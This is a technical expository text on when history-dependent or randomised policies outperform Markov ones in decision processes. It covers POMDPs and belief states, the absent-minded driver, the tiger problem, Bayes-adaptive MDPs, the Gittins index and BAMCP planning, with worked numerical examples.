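| Choice at the centre | Chance of seeing both rooms | Entropy of the average visits (bits) | Average entropy of one run's visits (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room not yet seen | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
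| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Always left | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.25 |

The coin makes up for the missing memory on average over many runs, because runs that visit only the left room balance those that visit only the right, but it doesn't guarantee that a single run visits both.

The example depends on the random first move and the deadline. If the agent chose both moves, it could go left first and right second, using only a clock. With unlimited returns to the centre, tossing a coin each time would be enough, as in the example of the kitchen and the garden.

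An agent that must visit several targets may have to remember which ones it has already visited, and k targets have 2ᵏ possible subsets. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (2014) proves that an agent that must reach every target with probability 1 can need memory that grows exponentially with the number of targets. In *Generalised Reachability Games*, Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues (2026) show that an agent playing against an opponent may need 2ᵏ − 1 memory states, or 1,023 for ten targets, but never more.

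### Maximum state entropy

In maximum state entropy exploration, an agent without a reward function tries to visit all states as evenly as possible, often to prepare for learning a task later. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) compares the goals in the last two columns of the table.

Randomised Markov policies are enough to maximise the entropy of the average visits, whether the visits are discounted, long-run or counted over a fixed number of periods. If the objective is instead the average entropy of the visits in a single run, some deterministic history-dependent policy is always optimal. The best Markov policy does strictly worse if it has to randomise in some state. It randomises there only because the right action depends on earlier visits, which a Markov policy can't take into account.

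Mutti and colleagues computed optimal policies for two processes with three states each. One is a simplified building with two rooms, where the agent chooses a room every time it reaches the centre. The optimal policy with memory alternates between the rooms for all nine periods and needs to remember only the previous state. The best stationary policy chooses each room with equal probability, so it often repeats one. In the other process, one state is hard to reach, and an agent that gets there late has to even out its earlier visits. Any memory shorter than the whole ten-period run therefore lowers the expected entropy.

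Finding a history-dependent policy that maximizes the entropy of state visits in a single run is NP-hard. The direct method treats every history as a state, so three states over ten periods give up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. Since entropy doesn't depend on the order of visits, the agent can instead remember how often it has visited each state, which leaves only 66 possible combinations of visit counts. With twenty states and twenty visits, however, there are about 69 billion combinations.

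Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, extend this to discounted visits and to other goals, such as imitating another agent's pattern of visits. They give an example in which the best Markov policy outperforms every stationary policy, and a history-dependent policy does better still. To act optimally, the agent needs only the current state and a running record of discounted visits to each state-action pair. It doesn't need to track time separately, because the record's total is different in each period.

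The record is easy to update but can take as many values as there are histories. At γ = 0.9, for instance, any two different histories of equal length that end in the same state leave different records. Santos and colleagues therefore have the agent plan before each action by simulating many possible continuations from its current record. In eight of nine combinations of goal and environment, this agent did better than the policy that is optimal for expected visits. In the ninth, the two did about equally well.

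Santos and colleagues give a simpler proof of NP-hardness, which shows that memory is not the only difficulty. An agent passes through a row of states, each with a number, and decides at each state whether to add its number to a sum. The penalty is the squared distance between the sum and a target. A policy with zero penalty exists only if some of the numbers add up to the target, and finding out whether they do is NP-hard. Nothing in this process is random, so the agent could choose all its actions in advance and needs no memory.

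### The best of several attempts

An agent may also have several attempts at a task and be judged on the best one, as often happens when researchers test language models on hard coding problems or proofs. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) study this objective, called max@k, in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent makes K attempts in a known MDP, which returns to the same starting state before each attempt, and the agent remembers its earlier attempts. The agent's score is the expected value of its highest return.

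In the paper's example, the agent has two attempts and two options. The safe option pays 1/2 but has a small probability q of failing and paying nothing. (The paper calls this probability γ, but there is no discounting here.) The risky option pays 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing.

A Markov policy may depend on the attempt number but not on how the earlier attempt went. Its best plan is to use each option once. The risky option succeeds with probability 1/4, and the score is then 1. Otherwise the score is 1/2 if the safe option works, so the expected score is 1/4 + (3/4)(1 − q)/2 = 5/8 − 3q/8.

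An agent with memory can start with the safe option. If that works, it has 1/2 in hand and loses nothing by trying the risky option, for an expected score of 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8. If it fails, the agent should try the safe option again, which is worth (1 − q)/2. The overall value is

(1 − q) × 5/8 + q × (1 − q)/2 = 5/8 − q/8 − q²/2

The paper prints q² instead of q²/2 in the last term, but its conclusion still holds. With q = 0.1 the plans compare as follows:

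| Plan | Expected best of two |
|---|---|
| Risky twice | 0.4375 |
| Safe twice | 0.495 |
| One of each | 0.5875 |
| Safe, then risky if it worked and safe if it failed | 0.6075 |

The safe option has the higher average payoff, 0.45 against 0.25, so an agent that maximised the average return of each attempt would choose it twice.

Memory can matter more with many attempts. Poiani and colleagues construct a case in which the best history-dependent policy scores about 1.24 times as much as the best Markov policy when the number of attempts, K, is large. With K = 100, the safe option gives a reward of 0.01 with probability 1%, and the risky one gives 0.5 with probability 0.01%. The agent should choose the safe option until it succeeds once, then use all its remaining attempts on the risky option, because a second safe success would add nothing. A Markov policy can't depend on whether the safe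 option has already succeeded, so it has to fix the split in advance, with roughly 69% of attempts on the safe option.

Poiani and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is deterministic and uses only the current state, the step and attempt numbers, the best return so far, and the reward collected in the current attempt.

They also show that an agent can need to know both its best earlier return and its current reward to act optimally. Suppose each attempt begins with a random reward of 0 or 1. The agent then either adds a sure 0.5 or takes a 1-in-4 chance of adding 1. On the last attempt, an agent that has just received 1 should take the sure 0.5 if its best earlier return is 0.5, because its score will then be 1.5, compared with an average of 1.25 if it gambles. If its best earlier return is 1.5, it should gamble, because the sure option leaves its score at 1.5 and the gamble raises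 it to 1.625 on average. An agent whose best earlier return is 0.5 should also gamble if it has just received 0, because its score will average 0.625 instead of staying at 0.5.

The number of possible values of the two extra numbers can grow exponentially with the length of an attempt. Poiani and colleagues handle this by rounding each reward to a grid. With grid spacing κ and H steps per attempt, the resulting policy loses at most 2κH and can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Exact planning is NP-hard even with two attempts, again because it can require checking whether some numbers from a given set add up to a given total.

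If the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, learning a good policy also takes more data than it does under the ordinary objective. Poiani and colleagues assume that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state. The number of samples it needs to come within ε of the best score is proportional to K, and the ordinary objective is the case K = 1. The hard cases are those where each attempt succeeds with a probability of only about 1/K. A difference of ε/K in success probability between two actions can then change the final score by about ε, because it counts in each of K attempts. Detecting a difference Δ between two probabilities near p takes about p/Δ² samples, which here is (1/K)/(ε/K)² = K/ε².

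## When the observed state leaves something out

The optimal policy in the basic theorem assigns an action to each state, so an agent that can't see the current state can't follow it. Suppose the machine's owner ships it to a distant site. Nobody reports on its condition, and the earnings go into an account the owner can't check. The owner still knows the wear probability and can order a repair in any period, which costs 2 plus that period's earnings.

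An owner who ignores the past has to repair with the same probability in every period. With γ = 0.9 and a good machine at the start, the best probability is about 6%, which returns 51.5, barely more than the 50.9 from never repairing. An owner who counts the periods can repeatedly run the machine three times and then repair it, which returns 56.1, the most possible without seeing the machine. An owner who sees it gets 62.8.

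The distant machine is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an ordinary MDP, all known to the agent, plus a set of signals and a probability O(o | s′, a) of receiving signal o when action a has led to state s′. The agent's history contains its past actions and signals, including any rewards it sees, but not the states. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building whose sensors sometimes report a corridor as a corner. Even with a perfect map, the robot has to work out where it is from what it has done and seen.

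Leaving something out of the state is sometimes harmless. The machine described earlier wears out with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5 once someone has repaired it. An owner who sees only "good" or "worn" doesn't know whether it has been repaired, which affects how likely it is to wear out. But the owner has a choice only when the machine is worn. Whether or not it has been repaired before, running it then leaves it worn and repairing it produces a repaired machine, so the missing fact never changes the best action.

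### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give the best-known example of an agent that can't observe everything it needs to know. A driver on a motorway gets a payoff of 4 for taking the second exit, which leads home, 0 for taking the first, which leads to a dangerous area, and 1 for passing both and spending the night in a motel. The two junctions look the same, and the driver can't remember whether one has already gone by.

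A driver who could count junctions would get 4. Without counting, a deterministic rule gives either 0 (always exit) or 1 (never exit). If the driver continues with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin gives 1.25.

The driver has to toss the coin separately at each junction. Tossing it once beforehand, to choose between the two deterministic rules, gives only an average of their payoffs, 0 and 1. Separate tosses let the driver do different things at the two junctions, which is necessary to get home.

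In the occupancy proof, a randomised policy was never better than the best deterministic one because the expected return was linear and had its maximum at a corner. That proof let the agent choose separately in each state, but the driver has to use the same p at both junctions, so the payoff is a curve that peaks at a value of p between 0 and 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell (1957), that randomising can be strictly better only if a single run can take the agent through two situations it can't tell apart. Other kinds of forgetting may lower the best payoff, but some deterministic rule is still as good as any randomised one. An agent that remembers all its actions and signals can distinguish any two situations in a run, because its history is longer in the second. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) makes the same point about POMDPs,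 where an agent with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomising.

The example became famous because the driver can want to change the plan without learning anything new. Suppose the driver plans never to exit. On reaching a junction, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, more than the 1 from following the plan. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Under the best plan, the driver reaches the first junction every time and the second two-thirds of the time, so any given junction is the first with probability 0.6. With that belief, the best p for the rest of the trip is 1/3 instead of 2/3.

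Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver does reason differently before the trip and at a junction, but that the two don't conflict if the driver at a junction chooses only for that junction and takes the behaviour at the other one as given. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where the 2 is the average payoff from arriving at the second junction and continuing there with probability 2/3. Since the two actions are worth the same, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan.

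### How much a memoryless agent can lose

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, asked how badly an agent can do if it treats its latest signal as the state. They use a process with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. A is right in one state and B in the other. The right action pays R and moves the agent to the other state, and the wrong one pays −R and leaves it where it is. With γ = 0.9 the returns are:

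| Policy | Return if the first action is right | Return if the first action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| See the state and act on it | 10R | – |
| Alternate between A and B | 10R | 8R |
| Toss a fair coin every period | R on average | −R on average |
| Always choose A | −8R | −10R |

Every gap in the table grows in proportion to R, so an agent that confuses just two states can lose an arbitrarily large amount. Choosing actions by coin toss recovers part of the loss, and choosing them according to the time step recovers nearly all of it.

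In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every state. Singh and colleagues show that a POMDP may have no memoryless policy that is best from every signal. In one of their examples, the agent has a choice of actions only at one signal, which two states share. Making one of the actions more likely raises the expected return from one signal and lowers it from another, so no memoryless policy is best from both. They recommend maximising the average reward per period instead, because in the processes they consider it doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

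According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, although memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems.

### Beliefs as states

An agent that remembers its history can do better, and it doesn't have to store the whole history. It can keep a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the current state is s given all its past actions and signals. Suppose it takes action a and then receives signal o. By Bayes' rule, its new belief is

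b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum over all states s is the probability of moving to s′. Multiplying it by O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of moving to s′ and receiving the signal o. N is the total of these products over all s′, which is the overall probability of o. Dividing by N makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares. The third is a goal that the agent recognises, and the others look alike. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three ordinary squares. If it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After another move east without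 seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, although it has made the same observation throughout.

The lecture notes *Introduction*, on partially observable models, explain why the update formula doesn't include the agent's policy. The probability of a particular sequence of states, signals and actions is a product that includes one factor for each choice the policy made. Those choices depended only on earlier signals and actions, so their factors are the same for every sequence of hidden states that fits the history, and they cancel when Bayes' rule divides by the total probability.

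To prove that the belief is a sufficient summary, take any history with belief b and any next action a. The expected reward, Σ b(s) r(s, a), and the probability of each signal, N, depend only on b and a. Given b and a, the signal determines the next belief through the update formula. Two histories with the same belief therefore give the same expected reward and the same probabilities for the next belief under each action, so the Markov property holds with beliefs in place of states.

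The POMDP is now a known MDP whose states are beliefs, so the Bellman proof applies. If there are finitely many actions and signals, the agent can reach only countably many beliefs from a given starting belief, and the theorem for discounted rewards covers countably many states. Therefore, some deterministic policy that uses only the current belief is optimal among all policies that use the agent's actions and signals.

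Kaelbling and colleagues credit this result to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). They also note that, oddly, the new process seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is in a good state. This does no harm because the agent computes its belief from the correct probabilities, so on average it is in good states as often as it expects to be. That would not be guaranteed if the agent had the wrong probabilities.

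A summary simpler than the belief is sometimes enough. The owner of the distant machine believes it is good with probability 1 after a repair, then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 over the next three periods, and should order a repair at 0.125. The number of periods since the last repair gives the same information. The lecture notes call a summary an information state if it is enough to predict the expected reward and its own next value. For an agent that sees the state of an MDP a few periods late, the last state it saw and its actions since that state occurred form an information state.

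### The tiger problem

Remembering only the most likely state, however, is usually not enough for an optimal policy. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game continues.

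An agent that hears the tiger on the left once is 85% sure it is there. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. If it hears the tiger on the left a second time, the probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about 6.7. The best action changes after the second sound, although the most likely state is the same.

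A sound on one side cancels an earlier sound on the other, so the belief depends only on how many more times the agent has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. The table compares policies that wait until this difference reaches a given size.

| Lead before opening | Chance of the right door | Average payoff of opening | Average number of listens | Average reward per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
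| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 0.98 |

The best rule is to wait for a lead of 2. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same rule for the discounted version of the problem when the agent starts out completely uncertain. An agent that remembers only the latest sound does best by never opening a door, and it loses 1 every period.

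With a fixed number of periods, the agent's best action depends on how many periods are left as well as on its belief. With two left, listening is at least as good as opening a door, however sure the agent is, because opening a door would move the tiger and leave the agent with nothing useful to do in the last period.

The same action can earn rewards, change the state and provide information, and the belief MDP accounts for all three effects. In the tiger problem, listening is worthwhile only because it improves later decisions. Solving the belief MDP gives the right amount of listening without a separate rule for gathering information. The same method works when the agent doesn't know how the environment works.

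### The cost of planning over beliefs

Using beliefs as states restores the Markov property but makes the set of states much larger. A belief over two states is a number between 0 and 1, and a belief over n states takes n − 1 such numbers, so the agent can't list an action for each possible belief.

When finitely many periods are left, a complete plan says what to do after each possible sequence of signals. Its expected return is linear in the belief, because it is an average of the plan's returns from each state, weighted by the belief. The value function, which gives the best achievable return, is therefore the largest of finitely many linear functions. In a problem with two states, its graph is made of straight pieces and bends upwards. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* proves the general result and uses it in an algorithm, with machine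 maintenance as its example.

Exact planning is hard because there are so many possible plans. The tiger problem has three actions and two signals, which give 3 plans for one period, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most plans are not the best for any belief, so an algorithm can drop them before planning for a longer horizon. For two periods, only five of the 27 remain. Even so, Kaelbling and colleagues found in 1998 that their exact method became impractical beyond about 15 states. Later methods find approximate solutions to far larger problems, for instance by planning only for beliefs that the agent is likely to reach.

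Carrying out an optimal policy can be much easier than finding it. In the tiger problem, the agent needs only a small counter to track how many more times it has heard the tiger behind one door than behind the other. Less accurate hearing requires a larger counter, because the agent should wait for a bigger lead, such as 5 when its hearing is 65% accurate instead of 85%. There is no known general limit on how much memory an optimal policy needs for a problem of a given size. Kaelbling and colleagues note that in some problems with only two states, no finite memory is enough.

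### When the value of an action depends on the policy

An agent that responds only to its latest signal faces a problem much like one in which the environment reacts to the agent's policy, as in Newcomb's problem. The motorway never changes, but the probability that the absent-minded driver is at the first junction is 1/(1 + p), so the value of exiting depends on how often the driver exits. Singh and colleagues found a similar effect in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience. In an ordinary MDP, the values it converges to don't depend on how the agent behaves while learning, as long as it keeps trying every action. In a POMDP they do, because the agent's behaviour changes how likely each hidden state is when it receives a given signal.

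Randomising can be optimal in both settings because the policy's probability enters the payoff twice, making the payoff a curve instead of a straight line. The probability applies at each of the driver's two junctions, and in Death in Damascus it applies to both the traveller's choice and Death's prediction.

A learner that estimates the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy. The driver's best plan is ratifiable because exiting and continuing both have a value of 1.6. Bell and colleagues also prove that every problem in their setting has at least one ratifiable policy, but that in some problems a learner normally can't converge to one, so it never settles on any policy.

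A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose a predictor draws its move with the same probabilities as the agent's policy, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −2 for a loss. If the agent leans towards rock, paper does best against the predictor. If it leans towards paper, scissors does best, and if it leans towards scissors, rock does. Only the even mixture is ratifiable, because all three moves then have the same value. But a learner that starts close to the even mixture and keeps shifting towards the move that is currently best will circle further away from it.

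The even mixture is also the worst policy in this game, with an average of −1/3 per round. Always playing rock ties every round and gets 0, the best possible result. An agent that compared whole policies would find this, but an agent that compares actions against the current prediction would always see paper as an improvement. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for one-step problems, including Newcomb-like ones, that represents its uncertainty by a set of possibilities instead of a single probability distribution and maximizes the lowest expected reward over that set.

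## Unknown environments with a prior

An agent may see the state at every step without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards. The owner of the distant machine had the opposite problem, knowing exactly how it behaved but not being able to see its condition. Suppose the agent has a prior, which gives a probability for each MDP it might be facing.

An agent has ten steps and two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.6. Option B gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. There is only one state, so a Markov policy can depend only on the step number. If it chooses B with probability p at some step, that choice can't depend on B's earlier rewards, so the expected reward for the step is 0.6(1 − p) + 0.5p. This is at most 0.6, so every Markov policy has an expected total reward of at most 6.

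An agent with a memory can try B once, keep it if it pays 1, and otherwise go back to A.

| Policy | Total if B pays 1 | Total if B pays 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always B | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Try B once, then choose | 10 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Know the truth in advance | 10 | 6 | 8 |

An agent that plans with the average of the possible MDPs treats each reward from B as a fair coin toss between 1 and 0. It chooses A at every step, so it never sees B's reward and earns 6. The average model gives the right probability for B's next reward but the wrong one for a series of rewards. B's second reward always equals its first, so the chance of getting 1 twice in a row is 0.5, but the average model makes it 0.25. The agent therefore can't take into account that trying B once would reveal all of B's later rewards.

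### Joining the state and the belief

We can treat the unknown MDP as a hidden part of the state that never changes. The full state is then a pair (s, M), where s is the state the agent sees and M is the MDP it is in. M determines how s changes and what rewards the agent receives. This is a POMDP in which the signals are the rewards and the visible states, so the belief argument for POMDPs applies. The agent needs to remember only s and its belief b, where b(M) is the probability that it is in M.

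When the agent takes action a in state s, its belief predicts each combination of reward r and next state s′ with probability

P_b(r, s′ | s, a) = Σ b(M) P_M(r, s′ | s, a)

where the sum is over all possible MDPs and P_M is the corresponding probability in M. Once it has seen r and s′, its new belief is

b′(M) = b(M) P_M(r, s′ | s, a) / P_b(r, s′ | s, a)

Let r_b(s, a) be the expected reward under the belief b. The Bellman equation for the joint state is then

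V(s, b) = max over actions a of [ r_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(r, s′ | s, a) V(s′, b′) ]

with the sum over all rewards and next states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, writes out the case in which the agent knows the rewards and only the transitions are uncertain. The process whose states are the pairs (s, b) is the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

The Bayes-adaptive MDP is a known MDP, because the agent can compute every P_b and r_b from its prior. As with beliefs in a POMDP, the theorem for discounted rewards therefore applies if there are finitely many states, actions and possible rewards, even if the prior covers infinitely many MDPs. Some deterministic policy that depends only on s and b is then optimal among all history-dependent policies. Because b depends on the history, the action this policy chooses in s usually does too, as *Knowledge is reward* (2021) also points out.

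In the owner's problem, the best action depends on both parts of the joint state. Suppose that half of all machines of this make are sound and wear out with probability 0.5, as before, and the other half are defective and wear out after every good period. The owner can't tell which kind this machine is, and it is now worn. With γ = 0.9, always repairing is worth 54.5 if the machine is sound and 36.8 if it is defective. Never repairing is worth 40 in either case.

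Let b be the probability that the machine is sound. Running it while it is worn reveals nothing. After a repair, it earns 10 for one period and then stays good with probability 0.5b, which proves that it is sound. If it wears out instead, b falls to 0.5b/(1 − 0.5b). Suppose the owner plans to repair now and give up if the machine wears out immediately. This is worth

−2 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × [ 0.5b × 62.8 + (1 − 0.5b) × 40 ] ≈ 39.4 + 9.2b

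which is more than 40 when b is above about 0.065. If b starts at 0.5, it drops to 0.33, 0.2, 0.11 and 0.06 as one repair after another fails at once. The owner should therefore make up to four repairs, and should never repair again if the machine wears out immediately after all four. The expected return is 46.1, compared with 47.2 for an owner who knew which kind of machine it was.

The owner's rule, "repair a worn machine if b is above 0.065", is the same in every period, so it is a stationary policy for the pair of condition and belief. It is history-dependent as a rule about the machine's condition alone, because whether the owner repairs a worn machine depends on what happened after earlier repairs.

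### Where exploration gets its value

As in the tiger problem, the agent needs no special reward for exploring. With ten steps left in the two-option problem, choosing A gives a reward of 0.6 and leaves the belief at 0.5. The agent can still try B on the next step, so the other nine steps are worth 6.9. Choosing B gives an average reward of 0.5 and moves the belief to 1 or 0, after which nine steps are worth 9 or 5.4, an average of 7.2. The totals are 7.5 for A and 7.7 for B, because B gives 0.1 less on the first step but 0.3 more on average over the other nine.

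A better belief helps the agent only if it can change what the agent does. If B instead gave a reward of either 0.55 or 0.45, the agent would choose A in both cases, so it would have no reason to try B. The agent also needs time to use what it learns. With n steps left, trying B gives an expected total reward of 0.5 + 0.8(n − 1), while always choosing A gives 0.6n, so trying B is better only when at least two steps remain.

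Even an unlikely possibility can be worth testing. If B is good with probability q, trying it first is worth 10q + 5.4(1 − q), which exceeds 6 when q is above about 0.13. At q = 0.15, the agent gives up a sure reward of 0.6 for an expected reward of 0.15 because, if B is good, it yields 0.4 more on every later step.

An owner who updates b but plans with the average wear probability, 1 − 0.5b, would explore too little. In a known MDP, repairing is the best policy only if the wear probability is below 8/9, so this owner would give up after two failed repairs instead of four and would get 45.5 instead of 46.1. This is slightly worse than never giving up, which is worth 45.7. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, quote a 1965 MIT report in which Cozzolino and colleagues warn that if a very good policy looks bad at the outset, an agent that plans with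 averages may never get the information that would correct its estimate.

All these values are averages over the prior. If B's reward is actually 0, an agent that tries B gets 5.4, and one that always chooses A gets 6. The Bayes-optimal plan is the best one on average under the prior, but for some success rates other plans do better. The survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists as a myth the idea that the Bayes-optimal plan always yields the most successes.

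### How large the joint problem is

Bellman and Kalaba already used the joint state in the 1959 version of their report on adaptive processes. It consists of a physical state and an "information pattern", the current probability distribution over what the agent doesn't know. They give the recurrence for an optimal policy over both. They also saw that the value function can't simply be tabulated on a computer, because it takes a whole distribution as an argument.

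Their remedy was to find a few numbers that determine the distribution. In their example, a controller steers a quantity that receives a random push of 0 or 1 at every step, and the probability of a 1 is unknown. Bayes' rule gives the same belief after m ones and n zeros whatever their order, so the controller needs only the quantity's current value and the two counts. If the prior is uniform, meaning that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the next push is a 1 with probability (m + 1)/(m + n + 2). Bellman and Kalaba (1959), in *On adaptive control processes*, applied the method to a device that keeps an unstable oscillator near its balance point while a partly unknown random force acts on it.

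Keeping counts instead of full histories makes small problems manageable. Suppose an agent has two options that each succeed with an unknown probability. Each pull has two options and two outcomes, so after 20 pulls there are 4²⁰ possible histories, about 1.1 trillion. A record of each option's successes and failures is just four counts that add up to 20, so there are only 1,771 possible records. To plan all 20 pulls, the agent has to work out its best choice for every record it could have before a pull. There are 8,855 of these, which is easy for a computer.

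However, the number of possible records grows quickly with the number of unknowns. Ten options give about 69 billion after 20 pulls. An MDP with unknown transitions needs a count for each combination of state, action and next state, so ten states and four actions require 400 counts. Duff and Barto call a state joined with such a record a "hyperstate" and describe the number of hyperstates as growing exponentially with the planning horizon. The tree of histories does grow exponentially, but if the planner merges histories with equal counts, the number of hyperstates grows only as a power of the horizon. The exponent rises with the number of unknown probabilities.

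In the thesis *Optimal learning*, Duff (2002) kept the full Bayesian model of Bayes-adaptive MDPs and looked for approximate solutions. One method estimates a policy's value by simulation and improves the policy in small steps. Another restricts the agent to a small number of memory states and adjusts how it moves between them. The resulting policies did better than simple heuristics.

### The Gittins index

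Some multi-armed bandit problems have an exact solution that avoids the joint table. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among several uncertain options, and the only state is what it knows about them. If the options are independent, pulling one reveals nothing about the others. Gittins proved in the 1970s that an agent that discounts future rewards can then act optimally by rating each option separately and always pulling the one with the highest rating, now called the Gittins index.

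The index of an option is the sure payment per step at which the agent is indifferent between taking that payment forever and pulling the option at least once, with the freedom to switch to the payment later. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the sure payment is λ. An agent that tries option B should keep it if it pays 1 and otherwise switch to the sure payment. This plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10λ = 5 + 4.5λ, while taking the sure payment from the start is worth 10λ. The two are equal at λ ≈ 0.909, so the agent should try B first if the sure payment is below about 0.909, even though B's expected payment is only 0.5.

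*The Gittins Index* (2025), a tutorial, proves that a policy is optimal if and only if it always chooses an option with the highest index. This greatly reduces the number of cases to compute, because up to 20 pulls of one option give only 231 combinations of success and failure counts, and ten options with the same prior can share one table of indices.

The tutorial also has an example in which the index does better than looking one step ahead. A searcher holds a prize worth 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes before choosing one prize to keep. The first box contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. Opening one box and then stopping gains 1 on average with the first box and 0.6 with the second. But the first box has an index of 12 and the second has an index of 13, so the searcher should start with the second. Starting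 there is worth 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with the first.

The theorem requires an option to stay unchanged while the agent isn't pulling it, which isn't the case with a fixed number of steps. Every pull of one option leaves fewer steps in which to use what the others might reveal, so their indices change too. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a case with two pulls and two options whose average payoffs are uncertain. The agent expects 0 from the first option, with a variance of 1, and its estimate for the second has a variance of 0.5. The index rule starts with the second option if its expected payoff is above 0.082, but the optimal policy does so only above 0.116. The difference was hardly noticeable in simulations with two options and short horizons, though. Computing indices for a fixed horizon also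 takes a lot of computation, as *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) notes in comparing them with simpler rules.

The index also fails if one option reveals something about another. Suppose exactly one of ten options gives a reward of 1 every time and the rest give 0, and a signpost gives no reward but reveals which one is good. Over ten steps, an agent that reads the signpost first earns 9, and one that tries the options in turn until it finds the good one earns 5.5 on average. An index that rates each option on its own puts the signpost last because it never gives a reward.

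In a general MDP, an action also changes the state and so affects which actions the agent can try next. Duff and Barto proposed treating the actions available in the current state as the options of a bandit. Pulling an option means taking that action and then following the policy that is best for the average model until the process returns to the same state. The agent takes the action with the highest index, updates its belief and builds a new bandit in the next state. This approximation accounts for some of the value of information, but the paper reports no experiments.

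### Planning with sampled environments

Another approach is to simulate possible futures instead of computing a value for every joint state. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), which does this, in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*. Before each real action, BAMCP builds a tree of possible futures that starts from the agent's current history and branches with every action and next state.

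For each simulation, the planner draws one complete MDP from the agent's current belief and uses it throughout. Within the tree, it picks the action with the highest sum of its average return in earlier simulations and a bonus that is larger the less often the planner has tried that action there. The planner gets the next state from the drawn MDP. When the simulation leaves the tree, the planner adds a new branch and finishes the simulation with a rough default policy. It then updates the average return of every action along the path. When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

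The planner never updates the belief inside the tree, because applying Bayes' rule at every branch would be slow. It doesn't need to, because the branch a simulation reaches depends on the MDP drawn for it. In the two-option problem, B is good in half of the drawn MDPs. Only simulations with those MDPs can reach the branch where B has just paid 1, so the average payment from B on that branch is 1, as it should be. Guez and colleagues prove in general that the MDPs that reach a branch have the same distribution as the updated belief there, and that the planner's choices approach the Bayes-optimal ones as the number of simulations grows.

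BAMCP also samples only the parts of an MDP that a simulation uses, which made planning 35 times faster in the largest standard test, a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect. The table gives average total rewards for BAMCP and three other Bayesian methods.

| Method | Nine-state loops | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3: tree search with upper and lower bounds | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
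| SBOSS: merges several sampled MDPs optimistically | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB: average model plus a bonus for rarely tried actions | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |

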